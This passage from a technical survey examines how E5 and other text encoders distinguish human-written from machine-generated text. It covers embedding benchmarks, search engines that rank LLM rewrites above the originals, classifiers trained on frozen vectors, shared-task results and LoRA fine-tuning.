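|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | Masked language model | 36.03 | 100.00 |
| StyleDistance | Style embedding | 30.10 | 70.08 |
| LUAR-MUD | Style embedding | 28.20 | 75.01 |
| Stylometric features | Counts | 24.10 | 0.87 |
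| STAR | Style embedding | 22.79 | 100.00 |
| BERT-large-uncased | Masked language model | 17.53 | 30.22 |
| GTE-base-en-v1.5 | Semantic embedding | 14.30 | 0.16 |
| Function words | Counts | 14.25 | 5.20 |
| E5-large-v2 | Semantic embedding | 9.48 | 0.20 |
| E5-base-v2 | Semantic embedding | 9.33 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Semantic embedding | 6.95 | 0.11 |

E5's scores of about 9.4 are above the roughly 4 expected by chance, so its groups are somewhat related to who or what wrote the texts. But the scores are well below 20, which a clean split between human and machine text would score even without telling generators apart. K-means therefore finds no such split in E5's space.

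The two rows of counts show that the texts contain a signal separating human from machine writing. The function-word vector records how often a text uses each of 390 words such as "the" and "you", plus 69 phrases such as "instead of". The stylometric features are surface statistics and counts of parts of speech. Neither method measures meaning, yet both score higher than E5, the stylometric features more than twice as high.

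The other semantic embeddings don't do much better. GTE was trained on single-source batches, which should have made it less likely than E5 to separate texts by register, but the later GTE models in STEB show no consistent pattern. The base model beats E5-base-v2 by 5 points, while the large model scores 8.36, a point below E5-large-v2.

Language models wrote many of Qwen3-Embedding-8B's training pairs, but its low score suggests that this did not make machine text stand out. The evidence is weak, because the model also did badly on the easy authorship pairs, with an AUC of 0.628, while the other eight semantic embeddings scored between 0.866 and 0.889. A model that leads at matching texts by meaning should do well on these pairs, where topic reveals the answer, so STEB's settings may not have suited it.

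### What lies behind a perfect score

The column for altered text uses only three datasets, all from the DetectRL collection. Each has 200 human and 200 machine texts. DeBERTa-v3-large therefore classified all 1,200 texts correctly. A single mistake would have lowered the average to 99.24, the score of the smaller DeBERTa-v3-base.

E5-large-v2 scores 0.20, which is no better than chance, since labeling each text by coin toss would average about 0.18. All nine semantic embeddings score 0.20 or less. This is a cleaner test than the main detection score because these datasets have only two labels.

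Rivera Soto and colleagues attribute DeBERTa's lead in detection to how it was trained. DeBERTa-v3 is a Microsoft encoder related to BERT. During its training, a masked language model replaces some of the words in a text, and DeBERTa has to identify which ones. The researchers point out that this is a form of AI-text detection that predates ChatGPT.

The explanation is plausible, but STEB doesn't test it. A test would need two copies of one encoder, one trained with the replacement task and one without, because DeBERTa also differs from BERT and RoBERTa in other ways. STAR, which is trained to match texts by author, also sorted every altered text correctly. Since the three datasets share a source, some quirk in how their texts were collected or altered could also have made them unusually easy for certain models. The results for stylometric features also suggest this, since these features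 do well on the main detection score but almost as badly as E5 on the altered texts. DeBERTa's perfect score comes from 1,200 texts in one collection, so it is a poor guide to how the model would do on other texts.

### BERT before, E5 after

STEB also offers something close to a before-and-after comparison, because it includes BERT-large-uncased, the kind of encoder from which the original E5-large started.

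| Test | BERT-large-uncased | E5-large-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (V-measure) | 17.53 | 9.48 |
| Detection, altered text (V-measure) | 30.22 | 0.20 |
| Authorship retrieval | 60.23 | 49.91 |
| Same author, easy pairs (AUC) | 0.825 | 0.885 |
| Same author, hard pairs (AUC) | 0.509 | 0.482 |
| Linguistic probing (accuracy) | 52.48% | 49.03% |

Authorship retrieval uses the mean reciprocal rank, which is 100 if a text by the right author always comes first. For probing, the classifier predicts which of five bands a text falls into on each of 46 features, such as its number of syllables, verbs or punctuation marks, and random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

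E5 does worse than BERT on most tests that rely on distances, but better on the easy authorship pairs, where topic helps. This is what one would expect if training had made distances depend more on topic and less on style. In probing, E5-large-v2 keeps about nine-tenths of BERT's advantage over guessing, but in detection it keeps only about four-tenths of BERT's advantage over random groups. Most of the information about surface features is evidently still in the vectors, where a trained classifier can use it, even though it now has much less influence on distances.

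The comparison has limits. Rivera Soto and colleagues don't state which weights E5-v2 started from, and if it wasn't this version of BERT, part of the difference may come from the starting point. E5-large-v2 has also been through both training stages, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the web pairs from that of the labelled data. The 46 features are ordinary properties of prose, so E5 could keep them and still lose whatever distinguishes a particular chatbot.

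### Search engines that prefer machine text

*Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2023; not the team behind *Promptagator*) studied search over collections that hold both human and machine text. Llama 2, a language model from Meta, rewrote every text in two collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 documents from Wikipedia). The prompt asked only for a rewrite. Human judges almost always found the two versions equally relevant to a search query.

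The rewrites stayed close to their originals in the embedding space of OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, with most cosine similarities above 0.95. On a two-dimensional map of the vectors, the human and machine collections overlapped almost completely. A detector that relied on distances alone would have had little basis for telling them apart.

Even so, search models based on BERT-like encoders tended to rank the rewrite above the original, which Dai and colleagues called "source bias". To measure it, they mixed the two collections and scored the search results twice, first counting only the human version of the right document as correct, then only the machine version. The bias is the human score minus the machine score, as a percentage of their average, so a negative value means the model ranked machine text higher.

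Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the experiment and added E5. These are the preferences for the top search result:

| Search model | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| ANCE | −47.0 | −26.9 |
| BERM (original figures) | −37.0 | −51.8 |
| TAS-B | −45.3 | −7.1 |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Contriever, no labelled data | +19.9 | +17.7 |
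| E5-base, web pairs only | −117.2 | +51.0 |
| E5, both stages | −22.7 | −29.4 |

ANCE's −47.0 reflects a score of 15.3 when only human versions counted and 24.7 when only machine versions did. The effect is largest for the top result, where a tiny difference in cosine determines which version ranks first. Over the top five results, the preferences of the first four models shrink to between −2.4 and −20.5.

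A consistent preference for machine rewrites shows that rewriting changes the vectors in a systematic way, but these numbers don't measure how far apart human and machine texts lie. If each rewrite's cosine with the query were just 0.001 higher than its original's, the rewrite would rank higher every time, even if the two vectors were almost identical. A model with no preference might still separate human and machine texts perfectly, along a direction that has nothing to do with relevance.

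### Is predictable wording the cause?

Dai and colleagues proposed two related causes. Their analysis suggested that machine text has a more focused meaning with less noise, which would make it easier to match with a query. It also has lower perplexity under the kind of language model these search engines are built on. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) developed the second idea in *Perplexity Trap* and argued that such engines overrate low-perplexity documents. *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025) notes that older methods, which match words, show no such uniform preference.

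Xion and Nejdl tested the perplexity explanation on individual pairs of texts. They attached BERT's word-predicting layer to each search model to compute perplexity with the model's own encoder, then checked whether the more predictable version of a passage also got the higher relevance score. If perplexity drove the preference, the two should agree well over half the time, but they agreed in close to 50% of pairs or fewer. Contriever's agreement on SciFact was 42.2%, and 46.1% after fine-tuning on MS MARCO. The test isn't conclusive, because a prediction layer made for BERT may give unreliable perplexities once the encoder has changed.

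Perplexity also showed little direct influence on relevance scores in a larger analysis. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) compared the two over about 57.6 million query-document pairs. The correlations for five search models ran from −0.021 to −0.033. They have the predicted sign, but correlations this small account for at most about a thousandth of the variation in scores.

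### How labelled data creates the preference

Both 2026 papers attribute the preference for machine text to training with relevance labels. In Xion and Nejdl's table, the models trained on MS MARCO's labelled searches all favour machine text, while those trained without labelled data vary in which they favour. E5 after its first training stage is the extreme case, strongly favouring machine text on scientific abstracts and human text on Wikipedia.

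Huang and colleagues examined 13 search models on 14 datasets. They took the top five results for each query, gave higher places more weight, and subtracted the machine share from the human share. The result runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). Averaged over the 14 datasets, the results for base-size E5 models are:

| Model | Average | Datasets favouring machine text |
|---|---|---|
| E5, web pairs only | −0.020 | 8 of 14 |
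| The same model, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | −0.107 | 13 of 14 |
| E5-v2, both of its own stages | +0.007 | 4 of 14 |

An average of −0.107 means that machine texts fill about 55% of the weighted top five. After fine-tuning, E5's preference moved towards machine text on ten datasets and away from it on four, which is a strong tendency rather than the consistent shift Huang and colleagues describe.

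The finished E5-v2 has almost no overall bias toward human or machine text, which seems to conflict with Xion and Nejdl's result for E5. But Xion and Nejdl count only documents that answer the query, while Huang and colleagues count everything in the top five. The two papers also use different versions of the Wikipedia data, and perhaps different versions of E5. Their results are therefore not a firm basis for saying that E5 is biased toward either kind of text.

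Huang and colleagues explain the shift by the passages in MS MARCO. Those that people had marked as relevant tend to have lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest of the collection, and machine rewrites differ from human originals in the same two ways. If a passage d has meaning M and surface features A, the ideal score under a contrastive loss splits into two parts:

s(q, d) = log [ P₊(M|q) / P₋(M|q) ] + log [ P₊(A|q, M) / P₋(A|q, M) ] + c

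P₊ is the probability among right answers, and P₋ is the probability among wrong answers (the negatives). The second term is zero if right and wrong answers with the same meaning are written the same way. If the right answers have smoother prose, the model learns to score smooth prose higher, which favors machine text.

This makes the choice of negatives important. In-batch negatives are right answers to other queries, so they have the same general style as the right answer. Hard negatives usually come from the rest of the collection. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO with different negatives, and the average preference changed as the theory predicts:

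- in-batch negatives only: −0.023
- in-batch negatives plus one hard negative per query: −0.097
- hard negatives only: −0.109

The model trained with in-batch negatives was also worse at search, and changing the negatives changes how hard the task is, so style may not be the only cause. But the result fits E5's first stage, which used only in-batch negatives and produced no uniform preference.

The theory doesn't obviously explain another of Xion and Nejdl's results. They took E5 after its first training stage and fine-tuned it separately on the human and Llama 2 versions of NQ320K. Its preference for the top result was +43.7 after training on the human version and −5.7 after training on the machine version. For Contriever the figures were +96.4 and −49.7. Every passage within a run came from the same source, so recognising machine prose could not have helped the model reject wrong passages.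 Training on machine text can apparently change how a model ranks such text even when the loss doesn't directly reward distinguishing it from human text.

### A small shift in a consistent direction

Huang and colleagues also subtracted the vector of each human passage from that of its machine rewrite. If rewriting had no systematic effect, these differences would point in unrelated directions, and in 768 dimensions the cosine between two random directions is nearly always below 0.11. On most datasets the differences were more alike than that, and the average difference pointed in a similar direction across datasets.

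They then used this direction to reduce the bias. With n as the average difference, scaled to length 1, they replaced each passage vector v with

v′ = v − (v · n) n

which removes the part of v that lies along n. They estimated n from 1,100 pairs taken from other datasets. On five datasets, the average preference for machine text fell to 10% of its original size in ANCE and to between 48% and 67% in four other models. It also fell in 23 of 25 tests with text from a newer generator, Qwen3-32B.

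The most detailed results are for DRAGON, a search model trained with relevance labels, so they don't establish that E5 has an equally consistent shift. They do show how human and machine texts can overlap almost completely on a map of an embedding space and still differ systematically. Subject matter spreads the passages over hundreds of dimensions, while rewriting moves each one a short way in roughly the same direction, so clustering reflects differences in subject rather than the shift from rewriting.

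## Classifiers trained on fixed E5 vectors, alone and with other features

Low scores on STEB suggest that k-means barely separates human and machine text in E5's space, but trained classifiers that use E5 vectors often tell the two apart. A small worked example shows how both can be true.

### How a classifier can succeed where clustering fails

Suppose a vector has eleven coordinates. Ten depend on topic and have a standard deviation of 0.2. The eleventh depends on origin, averaging 0 for human texts and 0.2 for machine texts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. Each coordinate is normally distributed within each group, and people and machines write about the same topics.

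Two texts of the same origin are typically √(2 × (10 × 0.2² + 0.05²)) = 0.90 apart. A human text and a machine text are typically 0.92 apart, so the distance between two texts is almost useless for telling whether they share an origin.

K-means with two centres searches for the split that most reduces the average squared distance from a text to its centre. Splitting the texts in half along a topic coordinate reduces this distance by 0.025, while separating human from machine texts reduces it by 0.010. K-means therefore splits the texts by topic, so each group is about half human and the V-measure is close to 0.

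A linear classifier can give the eleventh coordinate a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0, and set its threshold at 0.1. This threshold is two standard deviations from each group's average. In a normal distribution, 97.7% of values lie on the same side of such a point as the average, so the classifier labels 97.7% of the texts correctly.

In real embeddings, the difference between human and AI-generated text would lie along a direction that mixes many coordinates, not in a single coordinate. The argument still holds, because rotating all the vectors together doesn't change the distances between them or the accuracy of the best linear classifier.

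The classifier has to learn this direction from labelled examples, and it can go wrong in two ways. With 768 coordinates, a linear rule can separate almost any 769 texts perfectly, even with random labels, so only accuracy on new texts is informative. If the machine texts in a collection cover different topics from the human ones, the classifier will put weight on topic, so it will do well on similar collections and fail on others.

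### Logistic regression and boosted trees

Logistic regression is the usual way to train a linear classifier. It computes a weighted sum z of the coordinates, plus a constant, and converts it into the probability that the text is machine-made:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

In the example, the best possible sum is z = 80 × (eleventh coordinate − 0.1). The 80 is the gap between the two averages, 0.2, divided by the squared standard deviation, 0.0025. A text whose eleventh coordinate is 0.13 gets z = 2.4 and a probability of 0.92, while a text with 0.05 gets z = −4 and a probability of 0.02.

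Training starts from arbitrary weights and corrects them after each text. The error is p − y, where y is 1 for machine text and 0 for human text. Each update multiplies the text's vector by the error and subtracts a small multiple of the result from the weights. If the classifier gives a machine text a probability of 0.02, the error is −0.98, so the weights move towards the text's vector. If it gives 0.99, they barely move. In the example, people and machines write about the same topics, so over many texts the changes to the topic weights largely cancel out, while the changes to the eleventh weight add up.

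Gradient-boosted trees replace the weighted sum with a series of small flowcharts. A tree might check whether coordinate 114 is above 0.03 and, if so, whether coordinate 756 is below −0.01, then output a number that depends on the results. Each new tree learns to correct the errors left by the earlier ones, and the program adds up all the outputs. If three trees give 0.8, −0.3 and 0.6 for a text, the sum is 1.1, which converts to a probability of 0.75. With more than two labels, the program keeps one sum per label and turns the sums into probabilities with the same kind of fraction as InfoNCE. XGBoost and LightGBM are two widely used programs for gradient boosting.

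Trees can capture combinations of coordinates that a weighted sum misses, but each split tests only one coordinate. If a rotation spread the topic and origin differences of the example evenly over 768 coordinates, the best split on any one coordinate would be right only about 56% of the time. The trees would have to combine hundreds of splits to approximate the single weighted sum that logistic regression uses.

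### Eighteen sources and four encoders

Mohammed Ali and Yousif (2025), in *Interpretable Multi-Label Classification of Human- and Large Language Model-Generated Texts*, trained XGBoost on fixed vectors from E5-base and three other encoders. The task was to identify a text's source, with one label for people and 17 for families of language models.

The texts came from a public collection of 788,922 texts on Kaggle. Mohammed Ali and Yousif converted them to lower case, removed special characters, dropped rare sources and merged versions of the same model, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To balance the labels, they duplicated randomly chosen texts from the smaller classes. They then sampled 147,834 texts and used 118,267 for training and 29,567 for testing (about 1,640 per label). For comparison, they fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa, a compressed version of RoBERTa, on the same data.

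| Method | Accuracy | F1, all labels | F1, human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-base and XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| GTE-Large and XGBoost | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| MPNet and XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.61 |
| DistilBERT and XGBoost | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.71 |

Random guessing would be right 5.6% of the time, so all four sets of vectors contain a great deal of information about the source. E5-base scored highest, but only two points above DistilBERT, a compressed BERT with no training on text pairs. Most of the information XGBoost used therefore probably did not come from E5's contrastive training.

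The human label was the hardest of the 18 for E5, with an F1 of 0.62. Precision or recall was therefore at most 62%, so either the classifier attributed at least 38% of the human texts to a language model, or at least 38% of the texts it called human were machine-made. The overall accuracy barely reflects this because only one text in 18 is human. Fine-tuning helped here, although DistilRoBERTa still missed a third of the human texts.

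The high scores for other labels may be partly an artefact of duplication. Mohammed Ali and Yousif duplicated texts before splitting the data, so identical copies could end up in both the training and test sets. The final sample has about 8,200 texts per label. If a label started with only 4,000 different texts, about four-fifths of its test texts would have an exact copy in the training set, and the trees could classify them by memorising the copies.

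The results fit this explanation. With E5, the F1 is at least 0.98 for eight labels, including small families such as Psyfighter and Nous, but between 0.62 and 0.74 for people, GPT, OPT, Flan and "Text". If the small families needed the most duplication, they would benefit most from it. Mohammed Ali and Yousif instead attribute the five low scores to overlapping styles, because those models write in a human-like, conversational way. Both explanations could be true, and splitting the data before duplicating any of it would show how much each matters.

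They also recommend E5 with XGBoost for its speed, at 8 milliseconds per text against 34 for DistilRoBERTa. But they report the same 8 milliseconds for all four encoders, even though GTE-Large is about five times the size of DistilBERT. The figure probably covers only XGBoost, not the time needed to compute the vectors. E5-base is larger than DistilRoBERTa, so the complete method may well be slower.

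### Which coordinates and words the classifier used

Mohammed Ali and Yousif used SHAP to see which coordinates the trees relied on. SHAP assigns each coordinate a share of the prediction by measuring how the output changes when that coordinate is added to different subsets of the others. With E5-base, a few coordinates, chiefly 756 and 114, had large effects on many labels. With GTE-Large, the influence was spread more evenly.

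They also used LIME, which removes words from a text and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. On a passage about algorithms, the GTE-Large classifier's prediction depended mainly on "algorithm" and related terms. The E5-base classifier's prediction also depended on "one" and "provide", which have little to do with the subject. This one passage weakly suggests that E5 vectors carry general wording as well as topic.

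SHAP shows only how the trees use the vectors. If several coordinates hold the same information, the trees may use one and ignore the rest, making that one look indispensable. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) applies two stricter tests to the vector of the marker token at the start of each text. The first disables chosen coordinates and checks whether detection fails. The second copies their values from a machine text into the representation of a human text and checks whether the classification changes. Applied to E5, these tests would show whether coordinates 756 and 114 carry the signal or are just the ones XGBoost picked.

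### Fixed vectors against fine-tuning at PAN 2025

PAN is an annual series of competitions in which teams build text-analysis systems and the organisers run them on hidden test data. For its 2025 task of telling machine text from human text, *Unibuc* (Marchitan, Creanga and Dinu, 2025) trained four ordinary classifiers on fixed vectors and combined their predictions by majority vote. The vectors came from the last layer of Qwen3-0.6B, a generative language model, and not from E5 or the Qwen3-Embedding model that Alibaba later trained on text pairs.

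The team also fine-tuned several language models, including Qwen3-0.6B itself, which makes this one of the more direct comparisons of fixed vectors with fine-tuning. The training data comprised 23,707 essays, news articles and pieces of fiction. These are the F1 scores on a development set of 3,589 similar texts:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression on fixed vectors | 0.995 |
| Support vector machine on fixed vectors | 0.994 |
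| Majority vote of all four classifiers | 0.993 |
| XGBoost or LightGBM on fixed vectors | 0.991 |
| Fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B | 0.993 |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B | 0.995 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.997 |

The abstract reports about 99.4% for the majority vote. The support vector machine used here is also a linear classifier. Both linear methods slightly outperformed both tree methods, as expected if the signal lies along a direction that mixes many coordinates, but logistic regression and the majority vote differ by only about ten texts.

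Fine-tuning Qwen3-0.6B did not improve on logistic regression trained on its fixed vectors. The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning, because the team trained for only half a pass through the data and adjusted only a small set of added weights. It still shows that the information used for detection was already present in a model that had not been trained for embeddings or detection. Most of the remaining errors were fiction by Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 8B that the ensemble classified as human-written.

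The scores fell on the hidden test set. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task* that the team came tenth of 24, with an F1 of 0.905. The test included text from models told to imitate a seven-year-old or use Japanese word order, and machine text reworded by a paraphrasing program.

The organisers' own baseline, a much simpler linear classifier on TF-IDF features (counts that give less weight to words or phrases found in many texts), had almost the same F1, 0.904. Averaged over the parts of the test set, the Bucharest system wrongly flagged 1.1% of human texts and missed 14.2% of machine texts, while the baseline wrongly flagged 10.6% and missed 9.3%. The Bucharest system would therefore be much better for a school or publisher worried about false accusations. However, the organisers list only each team's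 best entry, so the Bucharest figures may come from a fine-tuned model rather than the classifiers on fixed vectors.

The same team used a frozen RoBERTa encoder on a harder PAN task, sorting texts into six categories such as "human-written, then machine-polished". They combined several of the encoder's layers and trained a small network on top. Its F1, averaged equally over the categories, was 0.592 on the development set and 0.427 on the test set.

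### E5 in a combined detector at PAN 2024

A team from the consulting firm Deloitte added E5 to two other sources of information for the 2024 competition. Abburi, Pudota and colleagues, in *Team Deloitte at PAN*, describe three components:

- **A trained detector.** OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, made for GPT-2 output, supplies a vector for the whole text.
- **Word probabilities.** Four versions of GPT-2 process the text. For each token, they give the probability of the actual token, the probability of the likeliest token, and how uncertain the prediction was. The team added the frequency of each word. A BiLSTM, a network that works through a sequence in both directions, condenses these numbers into one vector.
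- **E5.** The embedding is meant to represent the text's meaning.

The program joins the three vectors end to end, and a final layer turns them into a probability. The training data had 1,087 human news articles and 14,103 machine versions.

The competition was easier than ordinary detection because each test case paired one human text with one machine text, so the system could score both and choose the one that looked more human. In the eleven-coordinate example, this comparison would raise accuracy from 97.7% to 99.8%.

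The Deloitte team reports an average of 0.973 over five measures, slightly ahead of the 0.965 for Binoculars, the perplexity-based method. The official results in Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Overview of the “Voight-Kampff” Generative AI Authorship Verification Task*, are lower, partly because the organisers subtracted a penalty for uneven performance. They give one score for the main test and another for 70 variants, including German texts, extracts of 35 words and texts with characters replaced by lookalikes:

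| System | Main test | All variants |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned language models and Binoculars | 0.995 | 0.924 |
| BERT vectors and seven style features | 0.957 | 0.763 |
| RoBERTa detector, word probabilities and E5 | 0.950 | 0.843 |
| Classifiers on TF-IDF counts of 1,000 terms | 0.946 | 0.886 |
| Binoculars alone | 0.928 | 0.741 |

The Deloitte system ranked eighth of 30 on the main test and sixth over all variants, clearly beating Binoculars on both. But simple word counts did nearly as well on the main test and better over the variants. The Deloitte paper doesn't report results with any component left out, so it is impossible to tell whether E5 helped, hurt or made no difference.

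### Three designs at Defactify 2025

The next Deloitte entry came closer to separating the components. Defactify is a workshop whose 2025 competition had two tasks, telling human from machine text and identifying which model wrote the machine text. The human texts were *New York Times* articles, and six language models wrote counterparts to them (Roy, Singh and colleagues, 2026, *Findings of the Counter Turing Test*). Both sets covered the same topics, so a classifier using vectors that encode topic could not tell them apart simply by subject.

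Abburi, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated Text Detection*, compared three designs:

- **Full:** the PAN 2024 system, with the RoBERTa detector, the word probabilities and E5.
- **Optimized:** the same system with 11 style features in place of the word probabilities.
- **Simple:** only E5 and the 11 style features, joined into one list and passed to gradient-boosted trees.

The style features include the number of words and sentences, the average sentence length, the share of words that occur only once, the share of verbs and the share of lower-case letters. Some of these supply information that E5 handles badly, because E5-base and E5-large ignore capitalization and any text after the first 512 tokens, and average pooling divides out the length of the text.

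Here are the F1 scores of the three designs on the hidden test set, with those of the three leading systems that don't use E5 and whose features Roy and colleagues describe in enough detail to compare:

| System | Human or machine | Naming the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of fine-tuned DeBERTa models | 1.000 | 0.953 |
| XGBoost on style features and TF-IDF counts | 0.996 | 0.922 |
| XGBoost with features from NELA, a toolkit for analysing news | 0.995 | 0.762 |
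| Deloitte, optimized | 0.994 | 0.406 |
| Deloitte, simple | 0.974 | 0.627 |
| Deloitte, full | 0.949 | 0.190 |

The scores for telling human from machine text are less impressive than they look. The measure weights each label by how common it is, so if six-sevenths of the test texts were machine-made, as in the training data, a program that labelled everything as machine text would score 0.79. For naming the generator, all labels count equally, and the full design did barely better than random guessing, which would score about 0.15.

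Abburi, Bhattacharya and colleagues think the larger designs had weak attribution scores because they include the RoBERTa detector. OpenAI trained it to give a yes-or-no answer, and it did not adapt well to seven labels. That would explain why the simple design, which leaves out the detector, was the best of the three at naming generators and lost only two points at telling human from machine text.

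### The gap between validation and test

On the validation set, which the organisers released along with the training data, all three designs scored 1.0 for telling human from machine text and 0.9 for naming the generator. On the test set, their scores for naming the generator ranged from 0.190 to 0.627, so the validation scores had given no basis for choosing between them.

Neither the Deloitte team nor the organisers explain the drop. The test texts may have differed from the training texts in a way that training on noisy text helps with, because the winning team had trained its DeBERTa models on deliberately noisy text and kept an attribution score of 0.953. *Detecting the Machine* (Baidya, Baidya and Chawla, 2026) criticises detection benchmarks in general for usually testing one type of detector on one dataset under ideal conditions, and the validation scores at Defactify show how misleading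 such a test can be.

The scores of 0.995 for logistic regression on the PAN development set and 0.89 for E5-base with XGBoost are best read as upper estimates, because the test texts came from the same sources as the training texts.

### How much of the work E5 did

Every Deloitte design includes E5, so no comparison between them isolates its contribution. The optimized design replaces the full design's word probabilities with style features. The simple design removes the RoBERTa detector from the optimized one and also changes the type of classifier. The team says that combining only the RoBERTa detector and E5 performed comparably to the full design. This suggests that the word probabilities added little, but it doesn't show how much E5 and the RoBERTa detector each contributed.

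Training the same boosted trees on E5 alone, on the 11 style features alone, and on both together would show how much E5 contributes to the simple design. If the style features alone scored 0.97 at telling human from machine text, E5 would have contributed almost nothing, whereas a score of 0.85 would mean it had contributed a great deal.

The third-placed team in the human-or-machine task also used boosted trees, but with style features and counts of single words and word pairs instead of embeddings. It identified the generator with an F1 of 0.922, compared with 0.627 for the trees trained on E5 vectors and 11 style features. All the generators covered the same articles, so words that reflect only the topic could not have helped much. The word counts must have captured each model's preferred vocabulary, and the E5 vectors either lost part of that information or held it in a form the trees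 couldn't use on the test set. The two teams also differed in their style features and tuning, so the 0.295 gap can't be attributed entirely to E5.

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell whether a text came from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek. The best was right 97.1% of the time, against 20% for guessing. They traced the differences to how often each model uses particular words. Some of the differences remained after another language model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts, so they concluded that the content also helps to identify the generator. If so, even a vector that encoded only meaning could help to identify the source. But Sun and colleagues fine-tuned their embedding models, so their accuracy doesn't show what a fixed vector contains.

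Adding style features to an encoder doesn't reliably improve detection. At PAN 2025, one team combined five style features with the output of a fine-tuned DistilBERT. According to Bevendorff and colleagues, the system flagged 73% of human texts as AI-generated and ranked 23rd of 24.

### Which of these systems kept E5 fixed

The study of 18 sources and the simple design at Defactify both left E5's weights unchanged. The study used boosted trees, which cannot update the encoder that produces their input.

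The Deloitte papers don't state whether E5 stayed fixed in their neural designs. In the PAN 2024 system and the full and optimized designs, a network layer combines the components, and training could in principle have updated E5 through that layer. Abburi and colleagues call the original architecture "fine-tuning based", which may refer to all the components or only to the RoBERTa detector. They also don't give the size of the E5 model. Their results are therefore weak evidence about fixed E5 vectors, though they are still evidence about detectors that include E5.

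The word "frozen" in a paper's title is no guarantee of fixed vectors. In Pudasaini, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI Text Detection with Frozen Pretrained Encoders and Ensemble Learning*, only the first five layers stay frozen, and training changes the rest. The team trained three encoders on PAN 2025 data, with and without this restriction, and tested them on texts from a different competition:

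| Encoder | All layers trained | First five layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 80.8% | 83.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa detector | 79.6% | 74.8% |

Freezing the early layers improved accuracy for DeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa but reduced it for the OpenAI detector, despite the paper's conclusion that freezing helps consistently. In the first two encoders, full fine-tuning evidently changed something in the early layers that was useful for unfamiliar texts. Earlier training on GPT-2 output had already shaped the OpenAI detector's early layers, so more of them may have needed to change for newer generators.

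## Fine-tuning an E5 encoder into a detector

A classifier trained on fixed E5 vectors can use only the information that E5's training preserved in them. Fine-tuning trains the classifier and the encoder together, so the encoder can learn to produce vectors that separate human from machine text.

### How fine-tuning reshapes the space

When logistic regression uses fixed vectors, training corrects only its weights w and the threshold. Fine-tuning also moves each text's vector, in the direction that reduces the loss fastest:

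−(p − y) × w

where p is the predicted probability of machine origin and y is the true label (1 for machine, 0 for human). If a machine text gets a probability of 0.02, the push is 0.98w, towards the machine side. A human text with a probability of 0.9 gets a push of −0.9w. The program can't edit the vector directly, so it works backwards through the layers and slightly changes each weight that affects it. All texts pass through the same weights, so other texts with similar features move too.

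In the earlier example of vectors with ten topic coordinates and one origin coordinate, two texts were typically 0.90 apart if they had the same origin and 0.92 apart if they didn't. If fine-tuning stretched the origin coordinate tenfold, these distances would become 1.14 and 2.30, and a detector that only compared distances would start to work. But the best linear classifier would still be right 97.7% of the time, because stretching a coordinate doesn't reduce the overlap between the two groups. To improve on that, the encoder has to extract evidence from the text that the original vector lacked.

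Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DeTeCtive*, compared E5-base before and after fine-tuning, using a detector that gives a text the most common label among its nearest neighbours in a database of labelled texts. Fine-tuning raised average recall, the mean of the shares of human and machine texts labelled correctly, from 72.9% to 94.7%. Even without fine-tuning, E5-base scored well above the 50% expected from guessing, although k-means finds almost no split between human and machine text in E5-v2's embedding space. The nearest labelled texts are probably on similar topics, so small differences due to origin can decide which are closest.

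### LoRA

Full fine-tuning changes every weight in the encoder. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed for very large models. Much of a Transformer's work consists of multiplying a vector x by a matrix of weights W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ unchanged and adds a small trainable correction:

output = W₀x + (α/r) × B(Ax)

The matrix A reduces x to r numbers, where r is the rank, and B expands them to the size of the output. The constant α sets the strength of the correction. At rank 1, A measures how far the input points in one learned direction, and B adds a proportional amount of another learned direction to the output. Rank 8 allows eight such adjustments at once.

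E5-small uses vectors of 384 numbers, so a 384 × 384 matrix has 147,456 weights. At rank 8, A and B each have 8 × 384 = 3,072 weights, so training adjusts 6,144, about 4% of the original number. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. After training, the program can add the correction to W₀, so the detector runs no slower than before.

Training only a small number of weights is often enough. Hu and colleagues averaged 87.2 on eight language-understanding tasks with RoBERTa-base by training 0.3 million weights, compared with 86.4 for fine-tuning all 125 million. They took the 86.4 from earlier work, so the small lead may reflect different training settings.

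### The E5-small detector

*My LoRA Fine-Tuned AI-generated Detector*, by Zhou, Liu and Zhan, describes a public detector based on E5-small, which has 33 million weights. They used LoRA with a rank of 8 and an α of 16, which doubles the correction. They don't say which matrices they adapted, but if they chose two in each of the 12 layers, training adjusted 147,456 weights plus the output layer, less than half a percent of the model.

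The training data came from two sources:

- 10,000 tweets and 10,000 versions rewritten by GPT-4o-mini
- 80,000 human texts and 128,000 machine texts from the RAID benchmark

Three passes over the data took about two hours on one A100 graphics card. The results were:

| | "Raw" E5-small | Fine-tuned |
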